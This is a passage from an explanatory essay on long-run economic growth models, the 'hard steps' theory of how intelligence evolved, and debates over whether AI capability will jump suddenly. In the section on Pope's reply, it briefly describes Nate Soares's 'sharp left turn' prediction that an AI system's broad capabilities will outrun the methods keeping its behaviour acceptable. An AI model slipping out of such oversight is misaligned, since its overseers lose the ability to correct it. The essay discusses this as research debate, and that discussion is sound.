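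The model underestimates growth during the first century of industry and overestimates it since 1960. For output to become infinite in 2047, growth should have been roughly 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but the average since 2000 was 3.7 per cent. The model also can't explain the whole human past. When Roodman included estimates back to a million BC, the model implied a 98 per cent chance that growth would never take off.

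### One acceleration or several jumps

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. The table shows the problem by comparing the average growth between consecutive dates in Kremer's population series with the growth that Carter's equation gives for a population of that size.

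| Date | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth by Carter's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.0017% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 0.003% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.07% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.25% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The equation fits well over such an enormous range, but the figures, taken at face value, show a jump in growth as farming spread. In 4000 BC, growth was more than twenty times faster than the equation predicts. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, the growth rate rose fifteenfold while population less than doubled. If population size alone caused the increase, the growth rate would have to rise with almost the fifth power of population, and no later period shows such a steep relationship.

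The early population estimates are too unreliable to accept without caution. Roodman cites a database that gives a possible error of 100 per cent for 10,000 BC, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 25 per cent for 1700. If the world had 2 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, growth over the next 5,000 years would have been four times faster, and much of the jump in growth that followed would disappear.

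Agreement between the studies adds little support for their findings, because they share sources. Kremer and Roodman both took most of their early population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. DeLong built on Kremer's series, and Hanson on DeLong's. The economist Angus Maddison, whose income estimates Roodman used, also drew heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

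To check whether errors in the early data affected his result, Roodman raised or lowered all the figures, changing the oldest the most. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors that all go in one direction matter little, but the test is much less informative about scattered errors, which could hide a real jump or create a false one.

Hanson's hunting mode rests on even less data, since he used only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC. The earlier one, about ten thousand people in 2 million BC, comes from genetic evidence, which indicates how many individuals left descendants rather than how many were alive. The later one is half a million people in 750,000 BC, which Roodman traced to a calculation with an apparent arithmetical mistake. The corrected answer is nearly 10 million, which would be more people than were alive at the start of farming.

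The industrial revolution is much better documented than the start of farming. Growth during it was unusually fast by the standards of Roodman's model, which is evidence for a separate jump, though one large random shock could have produced the same pattern. For the start of farming, the choice between a jump and a smooth acceleration rests largely on guesses about the size of the population.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

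World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1 per cent. Carter's equation predicts that a population of 8 billion should grow by more than 3 per cent a year.

Kremer's fuller model explains the fall by letting population adjust gradually. Once technology improves faster than population can catch up, income rises above subsistence. At low incomes, richer people have more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer. Women averaged 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. New ideas still raise incomes, but higher incomes no longer lead to more people who could have ideas. AI could restore this link if higher output paid for more artificial researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the present growth of human research effort at under 5 per cent a year.

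The steady growth of income per person in the richest countries is harder to explain. In the United States, income per person has risen by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9 to 0.7 per cent. Roodman points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input grows steadily. When every input depends on output, growth nearly always speeds up or dies away. He therefore thinks the last two centuries could be a temporary departure from the longer trend.

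Part of the answer may be that each advance makes the next one harder, a proposal by the economist Charles Jones that Kremer discusses. In Jones's view, technology can grow steadily only if the population does too. This fits recent decades, and it needn't contradict the earlier acceleration, because population growth was also speeding up then.

Growth may not be exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that productivity, meaning output after allowing for the labour and equipment used, rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth is 2 per cent at first but only 1 per cent after fifty years. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts also fit this pattern.

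In Philippon's long-run data, the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This looks more like Hanson's jumps than Kremer's smooth acceleration, although Philippon's jumps are closer together and are followed by linear rather than faster exponential growth.

### Whether people changed

All these models treat people as equally inventive throughout. If brains improved after farming began, better brains might have caused some of the acceleration.

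In 2007 John Hawks and colleagues looked for human genetic variants that had become common so recently that long stretches of the surrounding DNA were still intact. They found so many that selection must have sped up greatly during the last 40,000 years, to perhaps a hundred times its earlier pace. The hundredfold figure that Yudkowsky mentions is based on this evidence. Their explanation resembles Kremer's model, with mutations in place of inventions. A larger population produces more mutations, including more that are useful.

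Hawks and colleagues had to infer the past from living people. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) used DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. Genetic variants become more or less common when populations move and mix, as well as through selection, so the team tested whether when a person lived helped predict their variants after accounting for how closely everyone was related.

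Researchers studying ancient DNA found 479 places in the genome with a better than 99 per cent probability of selection. Earlier studies had found at most 21. Many of the variants affect immunity, skin colour or body fat. The typical advantage was 0.86 per cent. By the formula used earlier, a variant with that advantage would take about 76,000 years to spread through a population of half a million. Selection could therefore make many variants more or less common in 10,000 years, but most of them would not finish spreading in that time.

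These results support Hawks and colleagues more on the amount of recent selection than on its cause. About two thirds of the favoured variants were much older than the selection on them, so they had probably become useful when diets, diseases or ways of life changed. At most a third look like new mutations that were useful from the start. The results are also evidence against Carter's claim that culture had overwhelmed selection, but only partly, because selection in a consistent direction explained only about 2 per cent of all the changes in the variants' frequency.

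### What the schooling scores can show

Akbari and colleagues also examined traits influenced by thousands of genetic variants, each with a small effect. For each trait they computed a polygenic score, which adds up a person's variants, weighted by how strongly each one predicts the trait in people today. They then measured how much the average score changed over 10,000 years, relative to how much scores vary among people today.

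| What the variants predict today | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Results on intelligence tests | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |
| Brain volume | no detectable change |

Hidden differences between populations can create false trends in such scores. The team therefore repeated the schooling analysis with weights from East Asian studies, which should not share the same errors, and found the increase again. Weights from comparisons within families gave weaker support, partly because those studies are smaller.

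The increase is therefore probably real, but it does not measure ancient intelligence. For nearly all of this period, nobody took tests, went to school or earned a salary, so selection must have acted on something else. The variants that predict more schooling overlap heavily with those that predict less body fat and a lower risk of diabetes, and selection may have favoured them for that reason. A variant that helps a child through a modern school might also have had a different effect, or none, on an ancient herder.

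The scores also predict little about individuals. If a score has a correlation of 0.3 with test results, an increase of 0.74 standard deviations would correspond to about 3 IQ points (0.74 × 0.3 × 15), even if every variant had always had the same effect as it does now.

The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that genetic change caused economic growth. Most of the increase happened more than 2,000 years ago, long before industry. In Iceland over the last century, selection lowered the schooling score while the economy grew quickly. The study also covers only one part of the world, and people invented farming independently in several others. The brain-volume score did not change, which fits the earlier suggestion that poor diets, not genes, made brains smaller after the Ice Age.

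### Hanson's forecast

Hanson asked what would happen if the next transition resembled the earlier ones. He divided industry's 6.3-year doubling time by the speed-up at each past transition. The new doubling time would be 2.1 weeks based on the change from animal brains to hunting, 1.3 weeks based on hunting to farming, and 2.3 weeks based on farming to industry. In his illustration, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

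He was less confident about when this might happen. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996, before he wrote the paper. Other ways of counting gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that a transition within a century was likely if faster growth is possible at all. He named computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

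The forecast is less precise than the close agreement between its three doubling times suggests. Hanson's other model, which adds four curves together, gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years from nearly the same data. The longest of these is more than a hundred times the shortest figure in his preferred model. One of the three speed-ups starts from the size of animal brains, and another depends on the two doubtful population estimates for the hunting mode. Only the change from farming to industry has good records on both sides, and growth has not yet reached its 6.3-year doubling time. The forecast gives some reason to take very fast growth seriously, but almost no reason to expect a particular speed or date.

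### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's objection, as described earlier, was that people with much the same brains produced the whole trend, so it need not continue once the researchers change. He had illustrated this with computer chips in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose human engineers double the speed of chips every two years, and AI systems running on those chips then take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI engineers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. If this pattern continued without end, the whole infinite series of doublings would take four years. Under the old trend, four doublings would have taken eight years.

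This is the same arithmetic as in Kremer's model, and it reaches infinity because the product improves whatever makes it. It also needs the same caution, because building factories and running experiments takes time however fast the engineers think. Some other limit would take over before the fourth year.

Hanson's method is partly defensible because he was already extrapolating across changes in what drives growth. Farming and industry worked in very different ways, yet the speed-ups were similar, so a new cause doesn't by itself make the comparison useless. But two transitions in world output are a small sample, and neither involved a better brain. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust the forecast, though it doesn't show whether growth would actually be faster or slower than predicted.

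Hanson had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, so he could not have detected a change in the growth rate during his hunting mode. Brains roughly doubled in size during that mode while his fitted growth rate stayed the same, but this does not show that better brains did little to speed up growth.

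## Other intelligent animals and the odds of intelligence evolving

Apes evolved into humans only once, which makes it hard to tell how much luck was involved. Other animals provide some independent evidence, because several lineages became highly intelligent long after they separated from ours.

### Five lineages

In 2002 a New Caledonian crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows of her species also bend twigs, so Betty may have applied an old habit to a new material.

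Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot called Alex to answer spoken questions about objects. When asked how many items on a mixed tray were of a particular colour and kind, Alex answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time, for numbers up to six.

In the 1980s Louis Herman taught bottlenose dolphins artificial languages made of gestures or sounds. The dolphins could follow sentences that were new to them, and could distinguish "take the pipe to the hoop" from "take the hoop to the pipe".

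In 2006 researchers painted a mark on the heads of three Asian elephants and gave them a large mirror. One repeatedly touched the mark, which it could see only in its reflection. Octopuses off Indonesia carry coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later hide inside them. Octopuses also learn quickly in laboratories.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives the dates below for when the crow, elephant and octopus lineages separated from ours. The animals' abilities evolved some time afterwards.

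| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | Likely obstacles to technology |
|---|---|---|
| Crows | 300 million years ago | Small bodies, and a beak that must do the work of hands |
| Parrots | 300 million | The same, and little use of tools in the wild |
| Whales and dolphins | about 90 million | Nothing to grip with, and no fire under water |
| Elephants | 100 million | One trunk, slow breeding and a huge need for food |
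| Octopuses | at least 560 million | Short lives, no parents to learn from, and no fire |

Nobody can rerun evolution to test these obstacles. Shulman and Bostrom point out that most of these animals, with the likely exception of whales and dolphins, can handle tools, so a lack of hands can't be the whole explanation.

### What repeated evolution suggests

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Its descendants evolved complex learning, memory and tool use more than once, so getting from a simple nervous system to a brain like a crow's or an elephant's probably does not take extraordinary luck.

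Intelligence in other animals is only limited evidence that human-level intelligence was likely to evolve. An octopus brain may work in a way that evolution could never extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program can beat any person at chess and do nothing else. The lineages also inherited some of the same features. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Similarly, the worm from which octopuses and humans both descend may have had an equally important feature of the nervous system that was very unlikely to evolve. Crows and parrots are also fairly close relatives among birds, so they are not fully independent cases.

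Above all, none of these animals reached human ability. The step from an elephant's intelligence to a person's could still be extremely difficult.

### Why only one lineage built a civilisation

The first species to build a civilisation may prevent others from doing so. Humans occupy most of the land and have driven many species to extinction, perhaps including the Neanderthals. This would explain why no second civilisation has appeared since ours, but not why none appeared earlier. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years.

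Greater intelligence is often not worth the energy it requires. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) notes that horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years and crocodilians for about 250 million without anything like general intelligence. In a stable environment, a large brain wastes energy. Klotz also cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in the wild, so some extra intelligence can help even when much more would not be worthwhile.

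Language may be another obstacle. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that symbols and the ability to interpret them are each useless without the other, so both have to develop together, and early misunderstandings can easily undo the progress. They see the same problem in the origin of the genetic code, since cells build the machinery that reads the code by following instructions written in that code. This is a conjecture, and they do not estimate how often evolution would solve either problem.

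A civilisation probably needs several things together, including a way to handle objects, life on land, a long childhood and language. Each of the five lineages has some of them. If civilisation does require the whole combination, it could be rare even though high intelligence is fairly common.

### The selection effect

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably do it too. Shulman and Bostrom object that evolution may have needed enormous luck. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where intelligence did evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

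How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom compare two:

- The self-sampling assumption tells people to reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings.
- The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

They illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, ten people come into existence, and if it lands tails, a thousand do. Each person has a numbered room. Suppose you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

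Under self-sampling alone, heads and tails start out equally likely. Everyone has a low-numbered room if the coin landed heads, but only one person in 100 does if it landed tails. Your low room number therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. If you add self-indication, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Your low room number then makes the two equally likely.

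The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. If one hypothesis implies 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as another does, its odds relative to the other rise by that factor, which would outweigh almost any evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little data. Under the same assumption, anyone who thought it even slightly possible that infinitely many similar observers exist becomes certain that they do.

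If we treat ourselves as a random sample of all intelligent beings, as the self-sampling assumption does, our existence is no evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve. Clever crows and octopuses are better evidence, because observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestors but need not find it in other lineages.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes an objection by Daniel Whitmire to the similar argument about the origin of life. Whitmire says we should ask how likely life on Earth was before it appeared, and not treat it as certain because we know it happened. Life on Earth would then be evidence that life starts easily. But with enough planets, life would probably appear somewhere even if it were very unlikely on each one, and any observers would live on a planet where it had appeared. Whitmire's reasoning works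 only if we had some reason to pick out Earth beforehand.

### Carter's argument from timing

The date humans appeared is another clue to the odds of intelligence evolving. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the warming Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. In 1983 Carter asked how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if a planet stayed habitable forever.

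Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should be similar to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth, so Carter concluded that it is probably much longer. Intelligence would then evolve on very few planets, and on those few it would usually appear late.

Carter suggested that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, changes so improbable that each has an expected wait longer than the time the planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time".

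The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Suppose there were seven hard steps and humans appeared 80 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable period. Among planets where all seven happened in time, only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, would have finished that early. With a hundred hard steps, the figure would be about two in ten billion. The timing therefore allows a few hard steps but rules out very large numbers.

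### Two locks

The hardest steps did not necessarily take the longest, as Yudkowsky shows with an example of two locks. Lock A takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours to open, and lock B anywhere from 0 to 20 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. Many people each have two hours to open both locks, one after the other.

In any particular six-minute period, the chance of opening A is 0.1/200, or 0.05 per cent, and the chance of opening B is 0.1/20, or 0.5 per cent. The chance that A takes between 1.5 and 1.6 hours and B takes between 0.4 and 0.5 hours is the product of these, 0.00025 per cent. The product is the same if the two times are swapped.

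Only one person in 2,000 opens both locks in time. On average, those who succeed spend 40 minutes on each lock and have 40 minutes left over, even though lock A is ten times harder than the other. These averages exclude anyone who was still working on lock A after many hours, because they ran out of time.

Hanson noticed the general version of this result in 1998. *New Hard Steps Results* explains that hard steps on successful planets are timed like random points scattered over the habitable period, however difficult each step is.

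### From ape to human

Suppose five hard steps occur in a habitable period of five billion years. They divide the period into six intervals averaging 833 million years, counting the time left after the last step.

The first interval is longer than *x* only if all five points fall after *x*, which has a probability of (1 − *x*/5,000)⁵ if *x* is in millions of years. The other intervals follow the same distribution. The chance that a given interval is no longer than six million years is therefore

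1 − (1 − 6/5,000)⁵ ≈ 0.6%

With only two hard steps, it would be about 0.2 per cent. Humans evolved from an ape-like ancestor in six or seven million years, so this change is a poor candidate for a hard step. Yudkowsky concludes that evolution from chimpanzee-like intelligence to ours was about as easy as it looks. Shulman and Bostrom say, more cautiously, that at most one hard step is likely to have happened since the split from chimpanzees.

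That caution matters because the calculation assumes that the step could begin only once an ape-like ancestor existed. If it could have begun with many other animals, it took much longer to occur than the calculation assumes, and it was only by chance that it occurred in an ape.

| Where the hard step could begin | Length of the wait (million years) | Chance of a wait this short |
|---|---|---|
| An ape-like ancestor | 6 | 0.6% |
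| A mouse-like mammal | 50 | 5% |
| An early complex animal | 500 | 41% |

Watson takes the last of these views and counts the origin of humans as a hard step. Several other lineages are also clever, which gives this view some support because apes were not the only possible starting point. The calculation is therefore evidence against a very improbable change that required an ape's brain, but not against an improbable change that could have happened in many kinds of animal.

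The 0.6 per cent is the chance of such a short interval if the passage was a hard step, not the probability that it was one. Someone with strong independent reasons to think the passage was hard could still believe it after seeing the dates, though less confidently.

Catastrophes might also make hard steps look quick. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo earlier progress. Planets then succeed mainly when the next step happens before the next catastrophe, so hard steps can come in rapid bursts. If a catastrophe undid the previous step every 100 million years on average, the chance of completing the next step within six million years would rise to about 6 per cent (roughly 1 − e^(−6/100)).

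The earlier origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and animals could still be hard steps, because they all took long enough to fit the model. Yudkowsky also thinks that a hard step could lie between the intelligence of a spider and that of a lizard. The number of hard steps depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. In *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, Hanson considers an estimate that life has another 1.75 to 3.25 billion years, which would leave room for only one or two hard steps, and none in the last half billion years.

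### Did the environment set the pace?

Carter could think of no particular reason why intelligence would have taken so long to appear if it evolves easily. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) answer that humans could not have breathed the air for most of Earth's history.

Humans are estimated to need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, based on the highest places where people live permanently. The atmosphere did not reliably reach this level until about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Open fires need more, about 88 per cent of today's level. Complex cells need far less, but there probably wasn't enough oxygen even for them until about 2.2 billion years ago.

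Mills and colleagues also question whether the proposed hard steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For example, biologists discovered that an amoeba had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria around 100 million years ago, a step they had long thought complex cells took just once, more than a billion years ago. Only three such amoeba species are known, and if they had died out early, nobody would have known that it happened twice.

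In other cases, the first success may have prevented a second. Early life may have eaten or outcompeted any new life that started, and oxygen later destroyed the conditions in which life began. A step that happened only once may therefore have been quite likely.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-step model. Their alternative also requires that oxygen was likely to build up. If photosynthesis that releases oxygen was itself a hard step, or if oxygen seldom builds up on planets that have it, then intelligence still depended on an improbable event. The oxygen threshold also does not explain the gap of about 400 million years between breathable air and the first humans.

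### Replies to Mills

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that an environmental account must explain why the main steps are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps about as long as the time Earth has left. Without hard steps, he could not see this as "anything other than a remarkable coincidence". Mills and colleagues accept that the five most popular candidates for hard steps fit the pattern, with an average gap of 840 million years. The fifth candidate is *Homo sapiens*, and the gap before it is measured from the origin of animals.

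The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. Watson and others use it as a test when choosing candidate steps, so their lists will tend to show it. The model also predicts gaps that are equal only when averaged over many planets. With five steps in five billion years, the model gives each gap a standard deviation of about 700 million years. The gaps between the five candidates have a standard deviation of 200 to 400 million years, so they are more regular than the model would usually produce.

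Watson combines the two explanations by adding periods during which the next step cannot happen because the environment is still changing. If these delays add up to Δ and the planet is habitable for a time *t*ₕ, the expected time of the last of *n* steps is

(*nt*ₕ + Δ)/(*n* + 1)

Watson takes Earth's habitable period, *t*ₕ, as 5.7 billion years and puts humans 80 per cent of the way through it. The best fit is four hard steps if there are no delays, and between two and three if there are 1.5 billion years of delays. One of the steps is the origin of humans, and Watson's candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells.

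This is a reasonable compromise, but the timing can't establish that any hard steps exist, because we have only one planet to go on and the delay is adjustable. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says the criticism has reduced the impact of "grabby aliens", a related model by Hanson and others of how civilisations spread through space.

Telescopes may provide better evidence. If Mills and colleagues are right, many old Earth-like planets should have oxygen in their atmospheres, whereas Watson expects that almost none do. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson recommends looking for gases such as methane alongside it. Oxygen and methane react with each other, so finding both would suggest that living things keep replacing them.

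### What changes if there were no hard steps

If Mills and colleagues are right, evolution did not need astronomical luck to produce human intelligence, which would support the premise that Chalmers and Moravec needed. Evolving intelligence on a computer might then require imitating the history of only one planet, and not also the histories of an enormous number of planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

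Their account, if correct, is another reason not to treat elapsed time as a measure of how hard intelligence is to build. The speed inference starts from the 600 million years in which animals had brains but no civilisation. For about the first third of that time, the air may have contained too little oxygen for humans. Engineers would not face that part of the delay, though the other 400 million years would still need explaining.

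If evolution had no hard steps, the conclusion about apes would hardly change, because there would be no hard step between apes and humans. Watson's view makes more difference, because it implies that a technological species was very unlikely to evolve. But the unlikely part could be one animal acquiring hands, life on land and language together, and AI developers do not have to wait for that.

A step that was hard for evolution because of how brains work might still be easy for an engineer. Yudkowsky gives the example of freely rotating wheels, which have evolved only a handful of times because the intermediate forms are of little use. People can design the whole wheel before making any of it.

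## AI development compared with evolution and culture

AI development need not repeat the history of the human brain, because engineers can build things that evolution almost never produces. But if it resembles that history even loosely, we might learn from it which stages of AI development will be slow and which fast. Yudkowsky argued that the last stage before human-level AI should be short. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that we can learn nothing about this from human evolution, because AI development lacks the feature that made human progress so sudden.

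### From *Homo erectus* to human level

Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI system as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. Evolution took nearly 600 million years to get from the first brains to *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.5 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. By this reasoning, engineers who had completed the first step should find the second easy.

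The argument assumes that, as intelligence increases, the difficulty of further gains changes in much the same way for engineers as it did for evolution. Yudkowsky has good reasons to think that gains are easier for engineers, since they can plan several steps ahead and natural selection cannot. But even if every gain is easier for engineers, the difficulty could still change differently as intelligence increases.

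| Stage | Evolution | Engineers, same shape | Engineers, different shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| First brains to *Homo erectus* | 598 million years | 80 years | 80 years |
| *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* | 1.5 million years | 10 weeks | 90 years |

Engineers are faster than evolution at both stages in either case. If the shapes differ as in the last column, engineers are about 7 million times faster up to *Homo erectus* and only 17,000 times faster after that.

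Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but thinks it unlikely, because it requires a particular irregularity that nobody has observed. He adds that humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures. Anyone who could build the brain of *Homo erectus* would already have built a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum and a system for recognising objects, and would have little left to add.

That answer works for someone building something like a *Homo erectus* brain, but AI developers took another route. Yudkowsky allows for this. If the two stages took equally long, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by some method as narrow as a chess program's, which did not lead on to human abilities. Language models are hard to fit into his argument because they learn mainly from text that people wrote, so they start from the products of human culture. They could write a passable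 essay before they could do a day's work unaided. Nobody can name the year in which AI reached the level of *Homo erectus*, so the second stage has no starting point to measure from.

The argument also treats evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty, which the fossils and the history of oxygen give reason to doubt.

### What counts as evolution?

Pope was responding to the "sharp left turn", a prediction by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Soares expects that an AI system will at some point become capable in many fields at once, and that the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable will then fail. He mainly compared this to human history, in which selection shaped apes for survival and reproduction, and their descendants later did physics and invented contraception.

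This comparison treats the training of an AI system as the counterpart of evolution. Training makes many small updates to the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, so that its output fits the data better. Pope thinks training is much more like a brain learning during a lifetime. Evolution changes the design of the learner rather than teaching an animal what to do from moment to moment, so its closest counterpart is the choice of network design and training settings.

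| In humans | Pope's counterpart in AI | A rival counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Choosing the network design and training settings | Training the weights |
| Learning in one lifetime | Training the weights | What a model works out during one task |
| Culture | Knowledge that stays in the weights or goes into later training data | Notes and results that one model leaves for the next |

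The choice matters because the human jump, on Pope's account, came from a mismatch between the first two rows.

### A billion updates lost at death

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second. Over a twenty-year generation, that comes to

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Evolution makes only one update per generation, when some individuals leave more offspring than others. Brains do over a billion times as much learning in that time, but in most species almost none of it accumulates, because nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies and its young start again.

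Through culture, people pass on some of what they learn. If they pass on one part in 10,000, each generation adds the equivalent of about 126,000 updates to shared knowledge. Pope concludes that culture moves roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. He considers this conservative, since a brain probably gains more from one update than evolution does. On this view, human capability could have jumped even if individual brains improved smoothly throughout.

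Pope argues that AI developers have no such reserve of wasted learning. They put most of their computing power into one large model and use small ones to choose its settings, rather than training millions of small networks and deleting each one after recording how well it did. For example, OpenAI predicted some of the performance of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

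Developers usually train each new model from scratch. Recovering all the computing used on earlier models would help, but it would not speed up learning 100,000-fold, because each model uses far more computing than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only 11 per cent as much as the newest (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on). If each uses three times as much, the total is 50 per cent.

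The calculation's weak point is its assumption that one cultural update is worth about as much as one genetic update. If so, culture would overtake genes as soon as a species passed on one part in 1.2 billion of what its members learned. A young chimpanzee that learns to fish for termites by watching its mother has surely received more than that. Acheulean toolmakers passed on the hand-axe for some 52,000 generations, yet it hardly changed. So the amount of learning passed between generations can't be the whole explanation.

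### How strong is the evidence from one jump?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Pope had gone too far in saying that evolution provides no evidence of a coming jump in AI. If human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, he argued, nearly everyone would treat that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. Civilisation's sudden rise must therefore count as evidence for a jump.

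Pope answered that observing a jump is evidence that intelligent systems generally tend to jump only if a jump would have been less likely without that tendency. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the tendency is as likely to exist as not, and that a human jump was certain if it does exist.

| Chance of a human jump without any general tendency | Chance of the tendency after seeing the jump |
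|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |

Pope believes that the top row is nearly right. He thinks a jump was bound to follow once brains could keep even a little of what they learned, and he calls Mowshowitz's gradual world close to impossible. Mowshowitz's logic is sound, but how much it should change anyone's opinion depends on a figure nobody can measure.

The archaeological record suggests that the figure is below 100 per cent. Hominins passed on skills for a very long time without their progress speeding up, and *Homo sapiens* lived through an earlier warm period of some 15,000 years without developing farming. Slow progress was evidently possible for a while, but nobody knows whether it could have continued for millions of years more. There is therefore evidence for a general tendency, but it could be very weak.

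Mowshowitz also objected to Pope's demand for a billionfold mismatch, arguing that a new way of learning only a thousand times better than the old one would still transform the world.

### Animals that already passed on what they learned

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputed the biology. Animals pass on useful information in many ways besides genes. They teach their young or let them watch, influence offspring through hormones before birth, and leave behind altered surroundings such as beaver dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. These make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. If passing on more learning were such an easy gain, it had many chances to evolve long before humans appeared.

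Kulveit suggests that something else changed first and made it worthwhile to pass on more. Perhaps each idea began to spread to more than one other brain on average. An idea that spreads less than that eventually dies out, while ideas that spread more can vary and compete as living things do. The copying model for stone tools has the same kind of threshold.

A reader objected that none of the animal channels can carry general knowledge without symbolic language. The objection is fair and would explain why beavers never accumulated knowledge as humans did, but it also supports Kulveit's argument. He replied that language is exactly the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly, and compared it to a short magic spell. A species might be well able to pass the spell on, yet gain nothing until one of its members happens to discover it.

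If the human jump depended on a discovery of that sort, Pope can't rule out an equivalent in AI by showing that training wastes little. Kulveit doesn't predict one, but he objects that Pope's argument works only if we understand what happened to humans, and he thinks we don't. He also warns against inferring the cause from people today. Modern children learn from others far better than young chimpanzees do, but thousands of generations of living with culture may have produced much of that difference after the jump began.

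### Byrnes's absent designer

Steven Byrnes, who studies both brains and AI safety, accepted in 2025 that evolution is a poor model of AI development and proposed another. In his model, a designer builds people with brains that can learn, then stays away for 100,000 years. The people invent mathematics, medicine and weapons without any further changes by the designer. For Byrnes, the important factor is how far a group of minds can get by itself between interventions.

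Byrnes thinks such progress requires people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope's argument deals mainly with sharing. Language models were already good at that, because they can absorb a large part of what people have written. But Byrnes thought the models of the time could not select ideas in a way that lasted. Scientists who find a mistake take it out of the next textbook, whereas a correction a model made during a conversation was lost when the conversation ended.

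Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. AI systems could do something similar with a program that checked proofs, but people developed mathematics without one. They relied on their sense of which ideas were plausible. That sense also works in law or military strategy, where no such program exists, though less reliably. Byrnes remarked that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. AI has since done so, as the next section describes, but mathematics is one of the few fields in which a computer can check the answer.

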